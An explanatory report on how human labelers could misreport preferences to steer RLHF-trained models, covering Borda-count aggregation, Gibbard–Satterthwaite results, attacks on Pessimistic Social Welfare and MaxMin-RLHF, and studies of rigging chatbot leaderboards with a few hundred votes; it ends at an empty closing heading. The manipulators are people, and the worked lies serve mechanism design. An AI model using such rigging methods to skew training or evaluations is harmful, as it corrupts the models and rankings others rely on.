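# Strategic misreporting of preferences when AI systems learn from many people's feedback

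## Why would anyone give false feedback to an AI system?

Strategic misreporting is stating a false preference to get a better result from a group decision. Voters do this when they abandon a favourite who has no chance of winning. Economists and philosophers have studied it in elections for more than half a century. It is now also a question for AI because developers train many systems on the judgments of large numbers of people who disagree. A person who knows how the developer combines those judgments may get a model closer to their own taste by giving false judgments.

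### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a language model that has already learned to continue text. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes three further steps. First, people called labelers or annotators read a prompt with two possible outputs and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, typically a neural network, which gives every output a numerical score meant to predict the labelers' picks. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. The trained model is called a "policy" when it is viewed as a rule for choosing outputs, possibly at random.

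Picks are not scores, so the second step needs an assumption that links the two. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a labeler prefers output *a* to output *b* depends only on the difference between their scores, *r(a)* and *r(b)*:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead to 88 percent. To fit the reward model, the developer searches for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable.

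The fitted scores would describe a single labeler with steady tastes and occasional lapses, but with many labelers they describe nobody in particular. The formula has one score for each output and no term for who did the picking, so fitting it combines the labelers' conflicting picks into a single ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this ranking follows Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0, which is the number of rivals the voter placed below each.

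At the best-fitting scores, the total number of wins the formula predicts for an output against all its opponents equals its number of wins in the data. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the output with more actual wins gets the higher score. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores, which means the totals no longer match exactly, but the order of the outputs doesn't change.

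The proof assumes a finite set of outputs, unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each output any score. It also assumes that the developer pools the comparisons anonymously. Real training departs from these assumptions. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, warns that annotation projects may oversample long or controversial outputs, and that different groups of labelers may judge different pairs. Either practice changes the voting rule implicit in training. Borda count therefore only approximates how pooled feedback behaves in any deployed system.

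How the developer uses the scores also matters. The Borda result concerns a policy that seeks the highest-scoring output. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that instead chooses randomly between two options, using the fitted probabilities. If labelers answer without noise and each labeler's share of the answers is the same for every question, this model behaves on average like a random dictatorship, a rule that picks one person by lottery and follows that person's preference.

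### A lie that works

Suppose five labelers rank three responses, A, B and C. Three of them prefer the order A, B, C, and the other two prefer B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A wins by 8 points to 7. The two who prefer B can make it win by falsely ranking A last and reporting B, C, A.

| Response | Everyone honest | The two report B, C, A | The two report B, C, A and the three report A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
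| A | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 5 |

B now wins by 7 to 6, even though three of the five labelers still prefer A to B and say so. The lie concerns only the comparison between A and C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to all the answers, including the false ones, gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's. The reward model therefore predicts a 58 percent chance that a labeler prefers B to A, although 60 percent of the answers comparing the two favour A.

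The two liars needed to know that A and B were close rivals and that C was no threat. The last column of the table shows the result when the majority also misreports its preferences. A wins again, but C, which all five labelers like least, comes within a point of winning. Conitzer and colleagues note that people who know little about the others' preferences, or about the rule, may have less incentive to vote strategically. They add that a designer often cannot guarantee such ignorance, just as a computer's owner cannot rely on obscurity for security.

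A labeler may give a false rating to move the average closer to the score they think is right. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a labeler thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to rate it 6 each. An honest rating of 3 would make the average 5, while a rating of 0 would lower it to 4.

### Why a different voting rule does not help

Like Borda count, almost every voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting. A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, proved that under three conditions the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's first choice always wins. The conditions are that the rule picks a single winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and people may have any preferences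 over the options. The survey chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* treats this theorem as a basic result of the field.

Suppose Ruth and Omar choose among A, B and C under a strategyproof rule that allows any of the three to win. Once Ruth has reported her preferences, the outcomes Omar can bring about with his own report form a menu, and strategyproofness requires that an honest report always get him his favourite option on it. If both rank the same option first, it must win, since otherwise one of them could gain by switching to a report that makes it win. Ruth's first choice is therefore always on Omar's menu, because he can make it win by ranking it first too.

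Suppose that Ruth ranks the options A, C, B, and that Omar's menu contains A and B but not C. If Omar ranks them C, B, A, the outcome is B, Ruth's last choice. Ruth would have done better to put C first, because C would then have won by agreement. Similar arguments rule out every partial menu, so Omar's menu must contain either Ruth's first choice alone, which makes Ruth a dictator, or all three options, which makes Omar one. The menu also cannot change from one kind to the other as Ruth's first choice changes, because Ruth could then sometimes block an outcome she dislikes by pretending to favour her second choice. The result extends to larger groups by induction.

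The theorem shows that someone can gain by lying in some situation, but not that most people can gain most of the time. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that deterministic rules a neural network learns from data can be manipulated in the same way as rules written by a person. The theorem's condition on preferences is the most likely to fail in practice, since labelers' tastes may have a known structure, and some proposed remedies depend on that structure.

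The theorem does not apply when there are only two options. In a majority vote between A and B, a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. In RLHF, each question to a labeler is a choice between just two outputs, so labelers would have no incentive to lie if each question were decided on its own. The incentive comes from combining answers across pairs, because an answer about A and C then also affects how A does against B.

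Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, but dropping the condition that excludes chance permits only a limited class of strategyproof rules. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategyproof rule that takes in rankings and uses chance is a lottery with fixed odds over unilateral rules, where only one person can affect the outcome, and duple rules, which restrict the outcome to a fixed pair of options. Examples include random dictatorship and drawing two outputs at random, then holding a majority vote between them.

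Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, carried the definition over to RLHF. In their set-up each labeler *i* has a true reward function, and the labeler's utility *J<sub>i</sub>* is the reward that the final policy π can expect to earn by that function. An honest labeler answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that the true function implies. A strategic labeler answers as if some other function were the true one. Write *D<sub>i</sub>* for the honest answers, *D̃<sub>i</sub>* for the false ones and *D<sub>−i</sub>* for everyone else's. A training method is strategyproof if, for every labeler, every false function and every possible *D<sub>−i</sub>*,

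$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(D_i, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(\tilde{D}_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

A learning method is approximately strategyproof, with tolerance ε, if no labeler can gain more than ε on average by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues define lying as answering according to false preferences rather than flipping individual answers, because a labeler who flips an answer may only be correcting a mistake. They show that existing methods for learning from diverse labelers fail by this standard, and that even one strategic labeler can do harm.

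### Who has a motive

Whether labelers would use such an opportunity depends on who they are and what the developer has asked of them. Conitzer and colleagues list the usual sources of labelers: the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, contractors such as Upwork and Scale AI, and platforms researchers build for the purpose. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labelers' judgments. Labelers may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what their community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

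OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered labelers' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and selected labelers partly for agreeing with them, using 75 percent agreement as a soft threshold. A paid contractor in that position has little reason to slant an answer, since doing so would only make the chatbot slightly different and might lose them the job. That same year, Anthropic's researchers left more room for personal views by letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and not filtering them by agreement.

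Labelers have much more at stake when they have authority. Coyne describes a procedure called Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body, chosen for example for its representativeness, picks the principles for training the model. A citizen who cares about how a chatbot discusses abortion, or a campaign group that can coordinate its members' answers, has good reason to consider how the organisers will count those answers. The organisers may well publish the counting rule for the sake of legitimacy, and participants can then work out how to exploit it. The motive to misreport therefore tends to grow as developers move from rulebooks and contractors toward public consultation.

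People can have sympathetic reasons for giving false feedback. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a neutral technical term, and an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues suggests why that is sensible. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students badly. A comparison records which output a labeler prefers, but not how strongly. A student who badly needs the information could compensate by falsely marking down competing outputs.

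Experiments outside RLHF have found that people change their behaviour when they know that an algorithm will learn from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. In five experiments, participants who believed that their choices would train an AI proposer changed those choices to teach it fairness, even when they could not benefit from the training. The sums were small, $1 to $6 according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a WashU news report. In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants rejected unfair offers even when they could earn more by accepting them, which suggests that they acted more from intuition about fairness than from strategic calculation.

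A study of music recommendation gives clearer evidence of calculation. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave 750 people a custom music player and told them different things about how its algorithm learns. Participants told that it learns mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants told that it learns from listening time. Nearly half reported adapting their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignore content they enjoy to avoid getting too much of it. These users were improving their own recommendations and had no opponents to outvote. The study shows that ordinary people adjust their feedback to their beliefs about an algorithm, which is necessary but not sufficient for strategic labeling.

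### Other reasons for bad labels

Most unreliable feedback probably isn't strategic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that labelers often answer without having an opinion, make up a preference on the spot, or interpret a word like "helpful" differently. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Low effort is another problem. A tired or hurried labeler clicks through the questions without trying to influence the model, and *Aggregation* lists fatigue separately from strategic annotation.

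Consistency checks can catch some false feedback, but they are poorly suited to catching strategic labelers. Under Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition, a strategic labeler's answers look exactly like those of an honest person with different tastes and can be just as consistent.

Sabotage is closer to strategic misreporting, since both are deliberate. Researchers who study sabotage typically assume that an adversary corrupts some fraction of the data, and try to limit the damage whatever the adversary wants. A strategic labeler wants a policy that suits them better, and will answer honestly if that is the best way to get it. A developer may therefore be able to get honest answers from a strategic labeler by changing how feedback is combined or paid for, but these changes give no reason for honesty to a saboteur who only wants the model to fail.

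## How far can misreporting distort the trained model?

The two liars in the Borda example had to report a false ranking. Some newer training methods also estimate how strongly each labeler feels, and choose the output with the highest total utility. Such a method would serve the student who badly needs the Pell Grant better than Borda count does, because it gives a strong need more weight than a mild preference. But it also gives labelers a reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel, which they can do without changing their ranking.

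Suppose two labelers value three responses as follows.

| Response | Value to labeler 1 | Value to labeler 2 | Honest total | Total if labeler 1 reports 0.2 for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Z is a good compromise and wins if both labelers are honest. But labeler 1 slightly prefers X, and can make it win by reporting any value below 0.3 for Z, such as 0.2. Labeler 1's utility then rises from 0.8 to 1, labeler 2's falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and true total welfare falls from 1.6 to 1.1.

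This lie is subtler than the Borda one because labeler 1 still ranks the responses in the true order. If the developer estimates values from Bradley–Terry choices, labeler 1 picks X over Z 55 percent of the time when honest and 69 percent when lying. Labeler 2 can respond by reporting 1 for Z, which makes Z win again, and labeler 1 can then report 0 for Z, which makes X win. Both are now misreporting their value for Z, the response that would serve them best as a pair.

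### One liar among many

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two methods published in 2024 for learning from diverse labelers are vulnerable to strategic misreporting. Pessimistic Social Welfare is designed to maximize the labelers' total utility, using cautious estimates where data are thin. MaxMin-RLHF is designed to maximize the utility of the worst-off labeler. The proofs assume that each labeler's utility is a weighted sum of an output's numerical features.

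In the example for Pessimistic Social Welfare, labeler 1 cares only about the first of two features and labeler 2 only about the second. Output *a* scores 1/2 on both features, while output *b* scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. With honest reports, *a* wins with a total of 1 across the two labelers, against 3/4 for *b*. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, their reported value for *a* falls to 0. Then *b* wins by 3/4 to 1/2, and labeler 1's true value for the winning output rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

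The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if labeler 2 cares equally about both features. With honest reports, the method picks *a*, which gives each labeler 1/2, because *b* would leave labeler 2 with only 3/8. But if labeler 1 claims to get nothing from *a*, they appear to be the worst-off labeler. If the policy has to settle on one output, the method then picks *b* because it gives the worst-off labeler more, according to the reports.

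The damage can be much greater than in these examples. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a case in which a single labeler drives welfare under Pessimistic Social Welfare almost to zero by claiming to care about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten labelers want accurate answers, an eleventh wants only humour, and nobody cares about emoji. Output A is accurate and has no jokes or emoji. Output B is inaccurate, full of emoji and barely funny. With numbers that fit the proof, A is worth 0.99 in total to the ten and nothing to the eleventh, while B is worth 0.1 to the eleventh and nothing to the rest.

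The eleventh labeler now claims to care only about emoji, as strongly as they really care about humour. B has an emoji score of 0.995, so it narrowly beats A, and true total welfare falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The same misreport works if B is even less funny, so welfare can fall as close to zero as one likes. The published abstract states that one strategic labeler can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare".

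This worst case is artificial. It needs an output that scores very high on an irrelevant feature and almost nothing on the features people care about. The liar must know that the emoji will be just enough to change the result, and gains only 0.1 from a lie that leaves the others 0.99 worse off. The ten honest labelers must also have weak preferences, each caring about accuracy a tenth as much as the eleventh cares about humour. If the developer rescaled everyone's preferences to equal strength, A would win by about 9.9 to 1. But rescaling doesn't always prevent the problem. In the earlier example with two labelers, *b* would still win, by 0.53 to 0.50. The proof shows how bad the outcome can be, but not how often anything like it would happen.

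### Training that stays close to the starting model

The proofs also let the policy move freely to any output. In practice, developers usually penalise a policy for moving away from the starting model, partly to stop it from producing odd text that happens to score well. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, studied whether misreporting still pays under such a penalty. They imagine a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm. Each group *i* reports its size *w<sub>i</sub>* and a reward function *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the company maximises the groups' total utility minus the penalty. With the most common penalty, called KL divergence, the trained model produces output *x* with probability

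$$\pi(x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x)\Big)$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model and λ is the strength of the penalty. A large λ keeps the model close to where it began.

The penalty itself gives a group reason to exaggerate, even when there are no other groups, because it is part of the company's objective but not of any group's utility. In an example with λ = 1, the only group has one member, who values one output at 1 and another at 0.5, and the starting model produces each half the time. After honest training, the model produces the better output 62 percent of the time. If the group instead reports 0 for the worse output, the model produces the better one 73 percent of the time, and the group's expected utility rises from 0.81 to 0.87.

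Sun and colleagues proved that when groups pay nothing for the service, a group can gain by lying whatever the other groups report, provided it likes some outputs better than others and sees at least a little value in all of them. For example, it can understate the value of its least favourite output. Honesty is certainly optimal for a group that values all outputs equally, because it has nothing at stake.

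If a group's least favourite output is worth nothing to it, the group cannot report a lower value for that output, because negative values aren't allowed. For such a group, Sun and colleagues calculated how a small change in each reported value affects the group's utility. If any of these effects is nonzero, the group can gain by misreporting, and they argue that at least one very likely is. The result requires a smooth penalty and a trained model that gives every output some chance of being produced.

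These theorems show that some lie benefits the labeler, but not that the benefit is large or that an obvious lie will work. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose the starting model produces each response equally often and λ = 0.1. Honest reports lead to Z 99 percent of the time. If labeler 1 reports 0.2 for Z as before, the model produces X 58 percent of the time and Y and Z 21 percent each. Labeler 1 gets nothing from Y, so the lie lowers their expected utility from 0.80 to 0.75. Their best lie with λ = 0.1 is to overstate the value of Z, which raises their expected utility by less than 0.001. If the penalty is half as strong (λ = 0.05), the original lie raises labeler 1's expected utility to 0.87. A strategic labeler therefore needs to know how the developer trains the model as well as what the other labelers want.

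### A test on a language model

Sun and colleagues also tested misreporting on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, in two tasks. In the first, a group that wanted harmless answers shared a chatbot with a group that wanted humorous ones. In the second, one group wanted summaries of Reddit posts to be faithful to the source and the other cared about their general quality. The researchers set the ratio of the group sizes at 3 to 7, 5 to 5 and 7 to 3.

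Sun and colleagues tested two ways of lying. A group could overstate its size, which requires no knowledge of the other group, or it could report a distorted reward function, β times its own minus (β − 1) times the other group's. The report is honest at β = 1. At higher values the group exaggerates its own preferences and pretends to dislike what the other group likes, much as labeler 1 did in Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples. When the groups paid nothing, both strategies benefited the group that lied, and the gains grew with the size of the lie. Sun and colleagues then tested a payment scheme designed to remove those gains.

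The experiment confirms that the incentive to misreport can exist with the outputs of a real network as well as in equations, but it is a weak guide to current practice. The model is old and small by the standards of late 2026. To save computing, the researchers trained one model on each of the two reward functions, blended the models in different proportions, and chose the blend that scored best on the reported preferences, rather than retraining for each set of reports. Because they chose only among these blends, exaggeration could do little except shift the choice toward the model trained on the exaggerating group's reward function. Each group was also simulated by a reward model and given an assumed size, and the researchers chose its false reports.

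### Do real people do this?

The best evidence that people steer algorithms on purpose comes from recommender systems. In the music-player experiment, Cen and colleagues varied both what participants believed about how the algorithm learns and what they stood to gain. Half expected personal recommendations at the end. The others heard that the researchers wanted to learn what music the general population likes. Those expecting recommendations pressed "like" or "dislike" on 3.6 more songs on average and quickly skipped 3.0 more. The effect on likes and dislikes was about three times as large among frequent users of music services, who presumably care more about good recommendations.

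Most of this behaviour is extra feedback, which need not be false, but a few participants described misreporting. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Another said they click "like" on YouTube videos they don't enjoy and "dislike" on ones they do, so that the site cannot pigeonhole them. The survey figure, that nearly half adapt their behaviour on real platforms, is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers and its counts varied considerably between sessions. About a quarter of the answers were too ambiguous to classify.

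RLHF labelers are in much the same position as the participants who expected no personal benefit, because the labelers' answers are pooled and affect a model that many people share. Those participants made less effort to influence the algorithm, so the experiment gives more reason to worry about organised groups, or people with a strong interest in the result, than about the average contractor.

Public chatbot leaderboards resemble RLHF more closely. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and the operators typically use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. A high rank brings publicity and revenue, so AI companies and their supporters have a motive to cheat. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used public voting data and found that a voter can help one model by voting falsely on comparisons between others, a weakness the rankings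 inherit from Borda count.

Rigging such a ranking may not take many votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that moving a model up or down takes roughly a thousand votes on a site without protection against bots and similar defences. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues improved models' ranks by adding only hundreds of rigged votes to a record of about 1.7 million. All three teams ran simulations on past votes without altering the live rankings. In January 2025 the operators of Chatbot Arena, the leading site of this kind, knew of no real attempts to manipulate their leaderboard and were adding defences. The simulations measure how vulnerable these rankings are, but not how many people would try to manipulate them.

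None of this research documents a case in which a labeler gave false feedback to steer a model trained with RLHF. Kleine Buening and colleagues motivate their work with a hypothetical example of labelers who slant their answers to reinforce narratives they favour.

### Telling strategy from noise

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that misreporting is rare, because misreporting can look like ordinary bad data. Ghafouri and colleagues found large inconsistencies in two public datasets of human ratings. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave the highest possible harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the lowest to a reworded version.

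These errors leaned in one direction, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower for harm, on a 100-point scale, than the other half did. This is why removing the most inconsistent raters flipped so many majority verdicts on harm. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have screened these raters out in advance.

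If some of the raters had been campaigning for a more permissive chatbot, the developer would also have seen a block of unusually low harm ratings that changed many majority verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues could attribute the pattern they found mainly to unsettled opinions and wording because the same people had contradicted themselves. Campaigners who lied consistently would pass the filter, and their share of the remaining votes would grow as it removed careless but honest raters.

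A developer who sees only the answers cannot check them against what each labeler truly prefers. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem by randomizing what they told each participant about the algorithm. The groups had similar tastes on average, so a difference in their behaviour had to come from what the researchers had told them.

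## What is lost by making honesty everyone's best strategy?

A developer who cannot tell false answers from honest ones could use a strategyproof training method, meaning one under which no labeler can gain by lying. Such methods exist, but all of them sometimes choose far worse outputs than a developer who knew everyone's true preferences would. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with *k* labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable social welfare, which is 10 percent with ten labelers and 0.1 percent with a thousand. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from the labelers' incentives, not from errors in estimating what they want.

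### Where the 1/k bound comes from

The proof treats training as a vote in which each output is a candidate and each labeler is a voter. Each voter values their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less, and everything else at almost nothing. If the method never chooses at random, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that either one labeler is a dictator or at most two outputs can ever win.

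Suppose there are ten labelers and labeler 1 is the dictator. Labeler 1's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, while labeler 1's second choice is everyone else's favourite. Labeler 1's favourite then wins with a total welfare of about 1, although the second choice would give nearly 10. If instead only two outputs can ever win, all ten labelers may rank both near the bottom, and welfare is then close to 0.

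Policies that choose at random are harder to analyze. The preprint's appendix applies Gibbard's 1977 theorem about voting with chance as if it allowed only lotteries over dictators and fixed pairs of options. The theorem also allows rules under which one person decides but does not always get their first choice. For example, a rule can draw a labeler at random and toss a coin between that labeler's top two outputs, which still gives the labeler no reason to lie. In the appendix's test case, every labeler has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice, which is worth almost as much to them. The coin-toss rule picks this second choice half the time, so it achieves more than half of the best welfare, rather than 1/*k*.

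Another gap is that Gibbard's theorem assumes honesty is best for every set of utilities that fits a person's ranking, while the appendix gives each ranking only one set. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, call this assumption a rather strong interpretation of strategyproofness. Two people with the same ranking can disagree about which lottery is better, so honesty may be best for one and not for the other.

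The bound still holds, because a simpler argument proves it for every method, random or not. Suppose ten labelers each want a different output, which is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else. The chances of the ten outputs add up to at most 100 percent, so at least one labeler gets their output no more than 10 percent of the time. Now suppose that output is worth 1,000 to this labeler, and the others' preferences stay the same. A strategyproof method cannot raise the output's chance, because the labeler could then have gained in the original situation by faking the stronger preference. The best output is now worth 1,000, but the method achieves at most 100.9 on average. As the labeler's preference grows stronger, the upper limit on the ratio of the method's average value to the best value approaches a tenth.

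If utilities cannot be negative, a random dictatorship with equal odds always achieves at least 1/*k* of the best welfare, because it gives each of the *k* labelers a 1/*k* chance of their favourite output. No larger loss can therefore be proved unavoidable.

The loss in this argument arises because a strategyproof method cannot give labelers more of what they want just because they say they want it badly. The published abstract describes the bound as a worst case, and it is little guide to the loss in ordinary disagreements. Kleine Buening and colleagues' own remedy, a median rule, avoids the bound by assuming more about the available outputs and allowing small gains from lying.

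### Efficiency before and after the lottery

Strategyproof methods can also choose one outcome when every labeler prefers another. In the earlier example with responses X, Y and Z, labeler 1 values them at 1, 0 and 0.8, and labeler 2 values them at 0.1, 1 and 0.8. The table compares three strategyproof lotteries with choosing Z.

| Rule | Chances of X, Y, Z | Labeler 1 expects | Labeler 2 expects |
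|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship with equal odds | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Draw two responses and hold a majority vote, with ties broken by a coin | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Draw a labeler and toss a coin between their top two | 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Always choose Z | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both labelers would rather have Z than face any of the lotteries. But once a random dictatorship has picked X, no change would help labeler 2 without hurting labeler 1, whose favourite is X. The same holds for Y with the labelers reversed. In economists' terms, random dictatorship is therefore efficient after the lottery (*ex post*), judged by the response chosen, but not before it (*ex ante*), judged by the labelers' expectations.

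Gibbard proved that this conflict is general for rules that use rankings of three or more options. A strategyproof rule whose final pick is always efficient must be a random dictatorship, possibly with unequal odds. The other two lotteries in the table do better here, but they can pick an inefficient response. For example, if both labelers agreed on the best response, the coin toss would still pick their second choices half the time.

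A strategyproof rule that is always efficient before the lottery must have a single dictator. Efficiency before the lottery implies efficiency after it, so the rule must be a random dictatorship. If two people each had a chance of being drawn, then for some preferences everyone would prefer a compromise like Z to the lottery.

Some RLHF methods use the strength of people's preferences as well as their rankings. A theorem by the economist Richard Zeckhauser, which Gibbard reports, covers these methods too, because it isn't limited to ranked ballots. According to the theorem, no system relying on self-interested voters can guarantee outcomes that are both efficient before the lottery and "nondictatorial" in a special sense. With two voters, an outcome is dictatorial in this sense if it is one voter's first choice and the other's last. X and Y are both dictatorial, so replacing the lottery with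 a fixed dictator would still produce a dictatorial outcome.

### Honest training can be inefficient too

Ordinary reward learning is not perfectly efficient either. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) discusses a 2024 theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues about reward models that score an output by a weighted sum of its features. When such a model is fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, or with many similar formulas, it can rank output *b* above output *a* even though every labeler honestly prefers *a*.

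For example, suppose all the labelers care mainly about humour, but three quarters want more of it and the rest want less. When two outputs are equally funny, everyone prefers the more accurate one.

| Output | Accuracy | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly careless answer | 0.98 | 0 |
| Mild joke | 0 | 1 |
| Good joke | 0 | 2 |

If the labelers answer every comparison honestly and without noise, the best-fitting score is about −0.18 times accuracy plus 0.62 times humour. The reward model therefore penalizes accuracy, which everyone likes, and ranks the careless answer above the careful one. This happens because both jokes beat both serious answers by the same 75 to 25, even though one joke is twice as funny as the other. Humour alone can't explain the equal margins, so the formula gives the jokes some credit for being inaccurate.

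This cannot happen if the reward model can give each output any score, because under Borda count an output that everyone prefers to another always gets more points. Nasipuri and colleagues report several partial remedies for restricted models. Ge and colleagues devised a rule that respects unanimous preferences if each labeler's ranking fits a weighted sum of features. Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that polynomial scores of limited degree don't solve the problem, but that it disappears if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly. Even then, the model can contradict majority preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues' own method penalizes a reward model for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On one dataset of real preferences, it produced 16 percent fewer such errors than the Bradley–Terry fit.

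### Voting choice by choice

Wojtowicz and colleagues get better results than the impossibility theorems allow by assuming that people's preferences have more structure. In their model, an AI system faces many separate choices between two options, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of the options' features. A person's welfare is their average utility over all the choices, relative to tossing a coin each time.

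They prove that settling each choice by a vote is strategyproof, as long as an extra vote for an option never lowers its chance of winning. A false vote between two options can hurt the voter but never help, and voters cannot exaggerate because a vote records which option they prefer, not how strongly. Majority voting on each choice qualifies, although it is neither a dictatorship nor a lottery over fixed pairs of complete policies. Random dictatorship also qualifies, because on average it gives each option a chance equal to its share of the votes, with each person's vote weighted by their chance of being drawn. A developer can replace the lottery with a single model that answers partly at random and gives everyone the same expected welfare, exactly or to any desired precision.

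Choice-by-choice voting can still be inefficient. Suppose three people vote on three yes-or-no questions, one belonging to each person. Each person gains 10 if their own question is answered yes, and 1 for each of the other two answered no. The majority rejects all three, so everyone gets 2, but approving all three would give everyone 10. Random dictatorship gives everyone about 4.7 on average.

### The measured cost of random dictatorship

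Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from four datasets of real choices between two options, then compared a random dictatorship with equal odds to the policy with the highest total welfare. A welfare loss of 100 percent would mean that the random dictatorship did no better than tossing coins.

| Choices | Welfare loss | Average gap between majority and minority | Held-out choices the estimates predicted correctly |
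|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Which chatbot response is better (Community Alignment, 2,387 annotators) | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Which recipient gets donated food (412 Food Rescue) | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The loss is larger where people are more divided, because a random dictatorship follows the minority more often. On kidneys and food, participants mostly agreed about which features count in an option's favour but differed over how much they count. The Moral Machine figure is probably too high, because the estimated preferences predicted people's other choices only slightly better than chance, and random errors in the estimates make people look more divided than they are. The food figure comes from only 19 participants.

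These numbers measure the loss from one strategyproof rule, and another could lose less. Majority voting, for example, would lose nothing if everyone cared equally about a choice, because siding with the majority would then maximize welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not measure how much majority voting loses on the four datasets. The comparison also assumes that the welfare-maximizing policy is based on everyone's true preferences, which it would not be if people lied.

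In theory, the loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this with an example in which one person has a strong preference and everyone else has the opposite one, balanced so that they cancel out in total welfare. Everyone also shares a weak preference about something else. Only this weak preference affects total welfare, but each person's ideal policy follows their strong one. As the shared preference gets weaker, the fraction of the possible gain that a random dictatorship achieves falls to zero.

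This is consistent with the guarantee of 1/*k* because the two results measure welfare from different starting points. Suppose one person gains 11 from a yes and another gains 9 from a no. Yes gives a total of 11, while a random dictatorship with equal odds gives an average of 10, or 91 percent of the best. But a random dictatorship between two people who disagree is a coin toss, so it gives no improvement when welfare is measured relative to a coin toss.

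### Is ordinary RLHF strategyproof after all?

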